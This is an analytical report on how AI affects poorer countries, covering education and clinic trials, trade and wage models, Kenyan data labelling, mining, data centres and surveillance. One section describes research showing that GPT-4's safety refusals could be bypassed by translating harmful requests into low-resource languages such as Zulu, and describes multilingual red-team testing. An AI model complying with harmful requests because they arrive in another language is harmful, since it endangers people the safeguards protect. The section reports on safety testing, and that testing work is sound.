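Some of the most encouraging results come from education. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested an after-school English programme in Nigeria. For six weeks, first-year senior secondary students worked with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, with teachers' guidance. Students who won places by lottery scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. De Simone and colleagues equate the programme's overall gains to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is large partly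 because students learn so little in an ordinary year. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may come from the extra hours with a teacher. Girls gained more than boys, and students who were already doing well gained more than the rest.

How students use AI can matter more than whether they have it. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than those without one. But when the researchers took it away for an exam, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it, apparently because they had been asking it for answers. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided this harm.

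*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built the tool, and the study compared clinicians with and without it across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. Fewer errors should still mean better care over time, but most primary care patients recover anyway, so a study has to be very large to detect a difference in recovery. OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, helped to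 run the study and has an interest in the outcome.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months, giving half of them a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start gained about 15 percent, but those who had been struggling lost about 8 percent. The struggling owners asked for help with harder problems, where the advice was less useful to them.

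Weather forecasting helps people who never use a chatbot. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment across 250 villages in Telangana, where farmers must decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. Some villages received a forecast of its arrival weeks in advance. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got better news than expected spent more on their crops. The experiment shows the value of a good forecast, but the forecast came from older statistical methods, not AI. AI makes such forecasts cheaper and more accurate, and in 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) cites gains in crop yields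 of up to 66 percent from text-message weather services in sub-Saharan Africa, though those services did not depend on AI either.

The trials partly support the objection to premise 1, since people in poor countries do gain from AI, sometimes a lot for very little money. But in Nigeria and in the Kenyan business trial, the people who were already ahead gained the most, and the successful projects relied on teachers, clinics or a government messaging service to reach people. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, so they would probably give better advice in a new business trial, but that would not give a struggling shopkeeper the money to act on it.

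### Free apps and open-weight models

AI use may spread further partly because capable AI has become cheap. Misra and colleagues estimate that China's adoption rate rose from 8 to 20 percent in the months after DeepSeek released a free chatbot in January 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes DeepSeek's growth across Africa and treats ease of access as a driver of adoption.

DeepSeek's app is free, but it runs on the company's servers, so the company can start charging for it or withdraw it. DeepSeek also releases open-weight models, which a university in Ghana, for example, could download, run on its own computers and train further on local languages. The university could keep students' data in the country and would not have to pay DeepSeek for each question. DeepSeek could not withdraw the downloaded copy, and the university could keep using it even if the company closed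 down or stopped releasing new versions.

Running the model still costs money. The university would need suitable chips, reliable power and engineers, or would have to rent computing power from a cloud company, probably a foreign one. The most capable models need the most hardware, but a small model may be enough for marking homework or answering a farmer's question about pests. In *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, the World Bank therefore recommends what it calls small AI, meaning affordable tools for specific tasks, adapted to local languages and needs.

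### A decade instead of a century

The World Bank makes the most ambitious case for such tools, announcing in August 2026 that AI might help poorer countries make a century's progress within ten years. It advises them to adopt existing tools first, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to develop frontier AI. This order makes sense for a government with a small budget, because a frontier model costs billions of dollars and most of the benefits in the trials came from applying models that others had built. In the meantime, however, poor countries would keep paying foreign companies for chips and cloud services and would have little influence over frontier models.

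The promised gains depend on electricity, internet access and evidence of what works. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet, according to the World Bank. The bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million people in the region by 2030. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics they need to take part in an AI economy. The World Bank also acknowledges that countries are running many AI pilots without knowing which ones work. A century's progress in ten years might be possible if governments fix these problems quickly, but the trials so far are too small and too short to test that claim.

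Rethink Priorities doubts that AI alone would be enough to make poor countries much richer. Its report considers three explanations from development economics for what holds these countries back: geography, including disease, heat and poor soils; weak or predatory institutions; and the difficulty of moving workers from farms into more productive industries. AI helps most clearly with geography. For example, neglected tropical diseases make up about 12 percent of the world's disease burden but attract less than 1 percent of research spending, and AI could make it cheaper to find drugs for them. But if institutions or trade are the binding constraint, meaning that growth can't rise until they improve, then better medicine and harvests will improve lives without making countries much richer. AI could also worsen the other two problems by helping autocrats watch their citizens and by automating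 the export work that poor countries rely on.

The report compares AI with M-Pesa, the mobile money service that spread through Kenya. M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families get through bad times, but the evidence that it raised economy-wide productivity is much weaker. Even those smaller gains depend on people to deliver them. A model that detects tuberculosis on an X-ray does not help a patient whose clinic has no drugs, so Rethink Priorities recommends that funders pay for clinics, supply chains and training along with AI tools.

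The bank and Rethink Priorities disagree more about what AI can do for a national economy than about what it can do for a patient or a farmer. Even if weak growth undermined the bank's forecast, a patient who got the right diagnosis would still have benefited. But about five in six working-age people in the South do not use AI, so most people there do not yet get such benefits from using it directly.

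## How AI affects jobs and exports in developing countries

People who never use AI can still lose income if their customers abroad use it. For example, when a bank in Ohio replaces its telephone agents with a chatbot, workers in Manila may lose their jobs. Such losses would strengthen premise 4, because the people AI makes poorer would bear its risks and have less income.

### How exports made poor countries richer

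Suppose a German worker can make four machines or 20 shirts in a week, while a Bangladeshi worker can make one machine or ten shirts. The German worker is more productive at both, but Germany gives up five shirts for each machine it makes, while Bangladesh gives up ten. If they trade at seven shirts for a machine, both countries gain. Economists say that Bangladesh has a comparative advantage in shirts, and they call the rate at which a country swaps its exports for imports its terms of trade.

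If sewing robots let the German worker make 40 shirts a week, Germany would give up ten shirts for each machine it made, so it wouldn't trade a machine for fewer. Bangladesh can already make its own machine by giving up ten shirts, so it would no longer gain from trade, and the sewing could move to Germany.

Over the past half-century, many East Asian countries escaped poverty by exporting manufactured goods, a strategy called export-led growth. They started with goods that needed many cheap workers, then used the foreign currency, tax revenue and skills they gained to move into products that were harder to make. Rethink Priorities points out that factory productivity in poor countries has tended to catch up with the world's best even under bad governments. That is much less true of farming and most services, so losing the chance to grow through factory exports would be especially serious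 for badly governed countries.

### What happens when AI replaces cheap labour

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, modelled how a whole country could lose in this way. In their model, the poor country owns no capital. Its workers make parts and sell them to rich countries, which use capital (machines, software and the skills of educated workers) to turn them into finished goods. World output is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is the labour of all countries, and α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, with the rest going to workers.

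When AI takes over some of workers' tasks, α rises. World output grows, but workers receive a smaller share of it. Wages fall if the loss in share outweighs the gain in output. For a small rise in α, this happens when capital per worker, in the model's units, is below e^(1/(1−α)), which is about 5.3 when α is 0.4.

In a hypothetical example, the rich and poor countries each have 100 workers, the rich country has all 400 units of the world's capital, and AI raises α from 0.4 to 0.5.

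| | Before AI | After AI, same capital | After AI, once capital has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 264 | 283 | 379 |
| Rich country's income | 185 | 212 | 284 |
| Poor country's income | 79 | 71 | 95 |
| Poor country's share | 30% | 25% | 25% |

With the same capital, the poor country is 11 percent poorer even though the world is 7 percent richer. It exports as much as before, but those exports buy fewer finished goods.

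The last column shows why the loss may be temporary. AI raises the return on capital from 0.26 to 0.35, so owners keep investing until the return falls back to 0.26. By then the world has 718 units of capital, each worker produces more, and the poor country earns a fifth more than at the start. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers always gain in the long run if labour is the only input that people can't accumulate and the long-run return on capital stays the same.

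They also describe how the loss could be permanent. If land or minerals limit production, their owners can capture the gains, and skilled workers can gain at the expense of unskilled ones. AI may also keep improving, causing new job losses before investment has made up for earlier ones. Even a temporary loss could be disastrous for a country that sells textiles to buy food and whose people live near subsistence.

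Mediocre AI could be worse for poor countries than excellent AI, because the damage depends on how much the technology adds to output. With only 200 units of capital in the example, AI would cut wages by a sixth while adding nothing to world output. With 1,300 units, wages would rise at once. The economist Daron Acemoglu calls machines "so-so automation" when they are good enough to replace workers but not to make the economy much richer.

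Korinek and Stiglitz argue that the jobs companies can most easily send abroad may also be the easiest to automate. A factory that needs few workers has little reason to be where wages are low, so companies may bring production home, which economists call reshoring. A government could tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no government can tax shareholders in California to support garment workers in Dhaka. Korinek and Stiglitz do not expect every developing country to lose, and they name China as a possible winner.

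### The IMF's great divergence

In 1800 there was almost no income gap between the world's regions, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026). Industrialisation then opened one, which historians call the Great Divergence. In the IMF working paper *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), Alonso, Berg and colleagues modelled whether AI could cause another. In their model, income per person starts 15 times as high in the rich region as in the poor one, roughly the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. They then double the productivity of "robots", meaning any machine or software that can replace workers, everywhere.

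The result depends on how easily robots can replace people, which the model represents as the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, both regions gain equally. At higher values, the rich region gains more because its higher wages give firms more reason to use robots, so it starts with many more of them. For example, if wages are ten times higher and the elasticity is 2, firms use a hundred times as many robots per worker (10² = 100).

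In the simplest version of the model, the poor region ends up richer but further behind the rich region. At an elasticity of 3, its output falls at first because its savers invest in the rich region, where robots earn higher returns. Savers later collect interest on those investments, while workers without savings have only their lower wages. Blocking this investment outflow would protect the poor region's output but eliminate almost all of its people's long-run gain in consumption.

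In Alonso and colleagues' model, the poor region's output falls permanently only when they include two kinds of worker and two industries. Robots replace unskilled workers, and the poor region, where only 2 percent of workers are skilled, specialises in goods that need unskilled labour. The price of those goods falls, and if robots replace workers easily enough, the region becomes permanently poorer. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price would rise.

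Today's AI is closer to this second case than to the one Alonso and colleagues feared. It writes software and drafts contracts much better than it sews or picks fruit, which should make factory and farm goods more valuable relative to office work. That would help Bangladesh, a clothing exporter, more than the Philippines, which sells office work. Cheap, capable robots would bring back the case that harms poor countries. The model may understate the harm from reshoring because it leaves out what workers and managers learn in factories.

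In December 2025 the IMF brought together about 50 of its staff and outside experts to discuss what would happen if, by the early 2030s, AI could do a wide range of both mental and manual work. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants expected rapid adoption to speed up reshoring and draw capital out of countries without reliable electricity or good access to data. They still thought AI would raise growth in low-income countries, but by less than in rich ones. These were judgements from group discussions, and they covered only five years.

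Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, present a formal model in which richer Asian economies adopt AI early, while poorer ones adopt it late and at first face higher costs of capital. The resulting gap is temporary but could last a long time.

In the World Bank's projections, too, AI would slow poorer countries' catching up without making them poorer in absolute terms. In the most optimistic case, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in emerging and developing ones. Poorer economies would still grow faster, but by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.9. The underlying estimates add up the time AI saves on tasks within each country, so they would not capture a fall in the price of that country's exports.

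### Evidence from job markets

Generative AI can automate a smaller share of jobs in poor countries than in rich ones. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, estimates the share at 4.5 percent in developing countries and 14.2 percent in high-income ones. Exposure is a broader measure that also counts jobs in which AI would assist the worker. It is about 60 percent in advanced economies, 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries, according to IMF research cited by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute.

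A study of online job advertisements in 84 economies, cited by the World Bank, found that advertisements for work AI can easily do fell sharply in high-income countries after ChatGPT came out. The fall in the other countries was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

The losses in developing countries are mostly in office work, often at companies with foreign customers or owners. In South Asia, monthly job listings fell by about 20 percent for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. Hiring slowed more at the local branches of multinationals than at purely local firms. Such jobs are few but matter for growth. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance provided 2 percent of jobs and 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019.

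Call centre jobs are especially exposed to AI because chatbots can do much of the work, and many of these jobs are in poorer countries. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes call centres for foreign companies, employs about 1.3 million people, according to the World Bank. In a trial the bank cites, an AI assistant raised customer service agents' output by 15 percent, which would let a company handle the same number of calls with about 13 percent fewer agents.

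Call centre jobs in the Philippines could grow for a while even if AI reduces the number of agents needed per call and the industry shrinks worldwide. Companies could close expensive call centres in rich countries first and send the remaining work to the Philippines. The job growth would end once chatbots could handle the difficult calls too.

### Will the routes out of poverty stay open?

Some people expect AI to displace workers slowly in poor countries because wages there are low. An American employer who pays $40,000 a year for a job would save money by buying a machine that does it for $8,000. An Ethiopian employer who pays $1,500 would save money only if the machine replaced at least six people. Much of the work in poor countries is farming, selling or caring for people in person, which chatbots can't do, and unreliable electricity slows automation further. The World Bank is optimistic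 about AI in poor countries partly because of this low exposure.

As AI makes rich countries richer, they may also buy more from poor ones. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, partly by cutting the cost of customs paperwork and translation. With cheaper translation, an accountant in Senegal could more easily work for clients in Japan. Low- and middle-income countries already account for about a third of exports of the goods AI depends on, but the largest exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, none of which is among the poorest.

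Low wages protect a barber in Addis Ababa from automation better than they protect a garment worker there. The barber's customers have to choose among local barbers, while a German clothing company can choose between Ethiopian workers and robots in Germany. Export jobs are at risk if a machine anywhere in the world can do the work for less than the local wage plus the cost of shipping.

Pessimists worry about countries that have not yet industrialised. *We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay in The Argument, argues that nearly every country that grew rich began with textiles, and that robots could take the whole textile market as soon as they are cheaper than workers, because few shoppers care who sewed their socks. The argument depends on robots soon sewing more cheaply than people in the poorest countries, but it gives no evidence that they will. The essay does acknowledge that cheap AI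 expertise could help poor countries build industries that sell to their own citizens.

Rethink Priorities adds that manufacturing was becoming a less reliable route to development before AI. Between 1990 and 2018, factories in poor countries caught up with foreign ones mainly in isolated parts of the formal sector that did little for the rest of the economy, and many people leaving farms went into informal services. AI is good at the entry-level tasks in call centres, data entry and basic coding that some economists had hoped could be an alternative. Labelling data for AI companies is no substitute, since it pays badly and leads to few better jobs. However, the World Bank lists lower barriers to entry among AI's benefits, as cheap tools let small firms in poor countries offer services they couldn't before. Services may therefore remain a route to development, though a different one.

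If the pessimists are right, the poorest countries could lose a great deal because factories never open there, even if no one loses a job. The low share of jobs at risk is a poor measure of this danger. Alonso and colleagues note that more than half of the growth in the world's labour force up to 2030 was expected to come from Africa, where many young people will be looking for the kind of factory work that Korean and Chinese workers once did. Rethink Priorities therefore wants economists to model how different kinds of AI progress would affect trade.

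The evidence so far favours the optimists on existing jobs, but the pessimists have a stronger case about the future of the poorest countries. The developing world as a whole looks unlikely to end up worse off in absolute terms unless robots become cheap quickly. That outcome is more plausible for countries that depend on one kind of export or on wages their citizens earn abroad.

### Money sent home by migrants

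Developing countries receive more from remittances, the money migrants send home, than from foreign aid. If remittances make up a quarter of a country's income and AI use abroad reduces them by a fifth, the country's income drops by 5 percent, even if no employer there uses AI.

In the IMF exercise, participants expected migration from poorer to richer countries to decline as rich countries needed fewer workers. Rapid automation would also strengthen political pressure to keep migrants out. Similarly, according to The Argument, voters may accept immigrants who fill jobs, but they see newcomers as a burden once there are few jobs to fill. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI might also compete with migrants for manual work.

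For some years, though, AI could have the opposite effect. Many migrants build houses, clean or care for the elderly, which today's AI doesn't do. If AI makes rich countries richer before robots can do this work, demand for it may grow and wages could rise. How much migrants' families gained would depend on how many migrants rich countries let in.

### Which data would decide

The two sides expect different things over the next several years.

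| What to watch | If displacement is slow and trade grows | If the routes are closing |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in Philippine and Indian outsourcing | Grow, with more complex work | Entry-level hiring falls first, then total jobs |
| New clothing and assembly factories in the poorest countries | Investors keep moving there as Asian wages rise | Investors build automated factories near their customers |
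| Prices of labour-intensive exports relative to imports | Stable or rising | Falling for years |
| Remittances | Rise with demand for manual work | Fall as rich countries admit fewer workers |

Export prices are the most direct evidence of whether a country is worse off, but a lower price does not always mean that it is. A fall in the price of shirts hurts Bangladesh if foreign robots caused it, but may do no harm if Bangladesh's own factories have become more productive. To tell which has happened, researchers would need to compare changes in the price with changes in the number of shirts each Bangladeshi worker makes.

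Investment in new factories would give an earlier warning than exports, because companies choose sites years before the exports appear. In outsourcing, the hiring of beginners would give a similar early warning, since a firm can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone. Total employment in the poorest countries will probably be the least useful indicator, because most people there work on farms or in tiny businesses, and neither side expects AI to replace them soon.

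## Harms that AI already causes in developing countries

Besides threatening jobs, AI already harms some people in poor countries more directly. Some label disturbing material for AI companies or live beside mines that supply chipmakers. Others are victims of people who use AI for fraud, propaganda or war. Nearly all these kinds of harm existed before AI, so only the additional harm should be attributed to AI.

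These harms are relevant to premise 4, because an arrangement is harder to defend if it is already harming the people it endangers. The way companies and courts treat today's victims also gives some idea of how the victims of a catastrophe would fare.

### Data work in Kenya

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with offices in Nairobi. Some described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. Sama's Kenyan workers labelled the passages so that OpenAI could build a detector for toxic content, which became part of ChatGPT and made it safer for users everywhere. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to a TIME magazine investigation reported by MobileSyrup. OpenAI confirmed that they had contributed and called the work necessary. People had already moderated social media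 for years, but chatbots gave companies a new reason to pay someone to read such material.

The best evidence of psychological damage comes from people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, viewing killings and child abuse during shifts of eight to ten hours. In December 2024 their lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions, according to Stockwell's *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024). Of the 185 people in the lawsuit, 144 volunteered for assessment, and 81 percent of those had severe PTSD, according to le Grange's *Kenya* (2024). Even if none of the other 41 had severe PTSD, the rate among the claimants would be about 63 percent. But people who felt ill had more reason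 to sue, so the rate among all of Sama's moderators was probably lower.

American moderators made a similar complaint against Facebook, which agreed in 2020 to pay them $52 million. The Kenyans have been in court since 2022, according to the American broadcaster WHIO. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled only in September 2024 that they could sue Meta, Facebook's parent company, in Kenya. The court called Meta's appeal "devoid of merit", according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub*. In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was liquidating and blamed the lawsuits, as Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). If Sama has no money left, the workers can collect only from Meta, which never formally employed them. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*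 (2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that follows Africa's technology sector, wants compensation for data workers and tighter rules on outsourcing.

Data work can also make people much better off. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* describes an experiment with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's free training. From 2017, researchers randomly assigned them to get the training, the training and a referral for a job at Sama, or neither. Two and a half years later, those with a referral earned 37 percent more than those who got neither, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. They also had more savings and were more satisfied with their lives. Training alone had no effect, so the gains came from the jobs. But those workers tagged images and sorted data, so the experiment didn't measure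 how reading about torture affects people.

The gains also depended on a few foreign clients. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes one of the workers, whom it calls Grace, who had been there for more than ten years and earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, about $230. She said her managers blamed a Swedish newspaper's exposé of the intimate footage that Meta's smart glasses capture. She also said Meta emptied the workers' task queues the night the exposé came out.

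Pay is low elsewhere in data work too. In WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), 57 Kenyan data workers described their conditions during the layoffs. Women had earned about 21,800 shillings in the previous month and men about 26,100. Most made at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover living costs plus the internet access, power and insurance they pay for themselves. Six in ten found the work mentally exhausting. The sample is small, and a workers' association helped recruit it while people feared for their jobs.

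AI companies also pay people to pretend to be AI. A Kenyan worker told 404 Media (*'AI Is African Intelligence'*) that he annotated pornography for eight hours a day and then began a second job posing as sex chatbots.

A worker with a grievance may not know who is responsible. Arends cites the Dutch research centre SOMO, which counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. A Kenyan organiser told Arends that the government is slow to protect workers because it wants to attract outsourcing investment.

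### Minerals for chips and batteries

In 2024 Nvidia disclosed that 37 of the 237 smelters and refiners in its supply chain used material from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025). American law requires such disclosures only for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, so the count leaves out cobalt, although Congo dominates the world's supply.

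Tantalum links AI hardware to violence more clearly than cobalt does. Manufacturers use it in capacitors, which steady the current on circuit boards, including those in servers. In 2024 the M23 rebel group seized the mines around Rubaya in eastern Congo, which produce about 15 percent of the world's tantalum ore. United Nations investigators estimated that M23 earned about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. Eastern Congo has been at war on and off since the 1990s, and phone and car makers also buy tantalum, so AI companies have added to the demand but did not start the conflict.

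AI contributes less to the harms of cobalt mining. Sahebi and Formosa describe frequent deaths and injuries among Congolese miners, some of them children, and toxic metals that cause birth defects in nearby communities. But most cobalt goes into batteries for cars, phones and laptops. Data centres buy batteries mainly for backup power, and many of those batteries contain no cobalt.

Unregulated mining of rare earths in Myanmar boomed after the 2021 military coup. China's imports of heavy rare earths from Myanmar rose from about 19,500 tonnes in 2021 to 41,700 tonnes in 2023, according to the campaign group Global Witness. Rethink Priorities attributes the boom to Chinese demand for semiconductors and notes that the revenue passes through ethnic militias and helps finance the regime. However, most heavy rare earths go into magnets for electric motors and wind turbines, so AI probably explains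 little of the increase.

### Electricity and water for data centres

UNDP expects data centres' electricity use to nearly triple by 2030. It worries that countries with fragile, fossil-fuelled grids will host "data farms" for the rest of the world, getting the pollution but little of the income.

A data centre burdens a small grid more than a large one. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria in Kenya, starting at 100 megawatts and perhaps growing to a gigawatt. At a gigawatt, it would need more than two-fifths as much power as the whole country used at its peak in early 2025, which was about 2.3 gigawatts. The one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance plans in Gujarat would add about 0.4 percent to India's peak. To supply a gigawatt, Kenya would have to build new power stations or ration electricity to homes and factories. Countries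 rarely face that choice with ordinary data centres, which need far less power.

The best-known dispute over data centres' water use took place in Uruguay, which the World Bank classes as high-income. During a severe drought in 2023, residents learned that a planned Google data centre would use 7.6 million litres a day, the amount that 55,000 people use at home. Google later switched to air cooling, which needs much less water but more electricity.

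Data centres also add to climate change, which harms poor countries more than rich ones. Sahebi and Formosa note that Google's emissions rose by 48 percent in five years and Microsoft's by almost a third after 2020, largely because both companies were building data centres. They also cite an estimate that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search, 2.9 watt-hours against 0.3. That estimate is out of date, since Altman put the average request at 0.34 watt-hours in 2025. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so AI's contribution to warming is still small, though it is growing quickly.

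### Weaker safeguards in other languages

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and they do most of this training in English. In 2023 researchers at Brown University tested GPT-4 with 520 harmful requests in several languages. The model complied with less than 1 percent of the requests in English, but it complied with 79 percent in at least one of several languages with little training data, such as Zulu.

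Safeguards have improved since then, but they still differ between languages. In 2025, government testers from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get around the safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI models that graded the answers were sometimes less reliable than human reviewers, so a developer that relies on automatic grading may not notice weak safeguards.

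A criminal anywhere can use a translation program to exploit gaps in a model's safeguards in Zulu, so deliberate misuse can endanger people who do not speak the language. Accidental harm falls on speakers of poorly supported languages, who get worse answers when they ask for medical advice. Sahebi and Formosa cite tests in which ChatGPT made up more facts in Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers, than in French or Chinese.

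Social media companies have neglected smaller languages for longer. Internal documents that a former employee leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook spent 87 percent of its time classifying misinformation on the United States, although only about 10 percent of its daily users were North American. That is roughly 60 times as much time per user as in the rest of the world. Facebook replied that the figure left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom work outside the United States.

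### Hatred, fake videos and fraud

In October 2021, during the war between Ethiopia's government and Tigrayan forces, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as a Tigrayan and alleged that he had links to the rebels. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son and two other petitioners are suing Meta in Kenya, alleging that its algorithms amplified hateful posts. The case returned to court on 12 November 2026 (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*), but the court has not yet ruled on this claim. Ethnic hatred and the war would have existed without Facebook, but a ranking algorithm can show a threat to thousands of strangers within hours. Such algorithms are AI but not frontier AI, so this case doesn't directly support premise 1 or premise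 2.

Newer AI models make fake evidence easy to produce. On the day of Bangladesh's general election in January 2024, fake videos on Facebook showed two independent candidates announcing that they had withdrawn. A video of the candidate's own face is more convincing than a leaflet making the same false claim, and on polling day there is little time to correct it. Sahebi and Formosa point out that tools for detecting AI-made content work best in English, but they concede that rich English-speaking countries may be more tempting targets, so it is hard to say where election fakes do the most damage.

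Fraudsters, too, have reason to target people with more money. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which every colleague was an AI-generated fake. Online fraud harms poor countries partly through the people forced to carry it out. The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that gangs might be forcing about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. The gangs were doing this before chatbots became common, but AI lets them write fluently in their victims' languages and disguise their faces on video calls.

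### Surveillance and war

Israel uses facial recognition cameras to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. According to research cited by Sahebi and Formosa, companies that work with the Israeli military test and improve the technology there with little regulation, then export it. Unlike checkpoints, the cameras can track people who have not been stopped and are not suspected of anything.

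A 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as targets, with minimal human checking. The army disputes this and describes Lavender as a database that analysts use to cross-check intelligence. If Abraham is right, AI increased the scale of the bombing, because human analysts could not have produced so many names so quickly.

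### How AI can weaken pressure for better government

AI may do more lasting harm by changing what rulers need from their citizens. Suppose a government can calm people who are angry about their clinics by spending $50 million on health care, or keep them quiet by spending $60 million on informers and censors. Improving the clinics is cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of watching and persuading people to $10 million, repression becomes cheaper, and the government can leave the clinics as they are. Rethink Priorities argues that rulers can then stay in power without running the economy well, which removes one of the strongest pressures on them to do so.

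Automation could also weaken citizens' influence over elites. Elites have often paid for schools and roads because they needed productive workers, and workers could strike for better government. When machines do the work, elites need the population less, and strikes do them little harm. Surveillance makes the problem worse by deterring people from organising.

Demand for minerals adds a third pressure, known as the resource curse. A government that relies on mining revenue can buy the loyalty of a few powerful people without taxing or pleasing the rest of the population. Rethink Priorities notes that many of the minerals AI needs lie in countries with weak institutions. If government gets worse, skilled people may emigrate, leaving fewer people able to improve it.

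The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found some evidence in China that AI surveillance helps governments suppress unrest. Local governments there bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and places that bought more had less unrest later. But China has a large police force that can act on what the cameras show, and many poorer states don't. The argument that automation gives rulers less reason to care about their people also fits some countries better than others. In the poorest countries, most people farm or trade informally, so rulers who live off minerals or aid never depended much on their work. The government of an industrialising country such as Vietnam depends more on its workers, so it would lose more of its reason to care about them if robots replaced them.

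AI can also strengthen good governments, for example by detecting tax fraud or monitoring land use from satellites. Rethink Priorities thinks this works only where leaders already want to enforce the rules against powerful people. Elsewhere, a government may install the software but enforce the rules no better than before.

### Whether the harms are disproportionate

Sahebi and Formosa conclude that many of AI's harms fall on poorer countries while many of its benefits go to rich ones. They use Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, a theory that justice requires everyone to be able to reach a decent minimum of things such as health, safety and control over their surroundings. They argue that AI makes this harder for people who are already vulnerable. The approach suits comparisons between rich and poor because losing $100 may annoy one person but deprive another of a month's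 food. However, Sahebi and Formosa do not estimate AI's net effect on anyone, and the Nairobi experiment suggests that a data job can raise a person's capabilities overall.

To show that a harm is disproportionate, we need to compare it between countries per head, relative to income and against the benefits people receive. Mining deaths and $2-an-hour labelling of toxic text are clearly disproportionate per head, since rich countries have very little of either.

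Whether fraud harms poor countries more than rich ones depends on whether losses are measured in dollars or as a share of income. Americans reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024, most of which probably had little to do with AI. That is about $49 per person, or 0.06 percent of average income. A country with an income of $2,000 per person would lose the same share at about $1.15 per person. Poor countries almost certainly lose less money to fraud, but they could still lose a larger share of their income. Reliable figures are scarce because many victims have no agency to report to.

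The third comparison, harm per AI user, is the least favourable to AI. According to UNDP, two in three people use AI in some rich countries, but only about 5 percent do in many low-income countries. If a harm such as additional warming were the same per head everywhere, those low-income countries would bear about 13 times as much per AI user as those rich countries. Harm from false answers, by contrast, grows with use, and Sahebi and Formosa accept that it is probably greatest in rich countries. They treat it as a safety problem and reserve the word "injustice" mainly for harms that come without AI's benefits.

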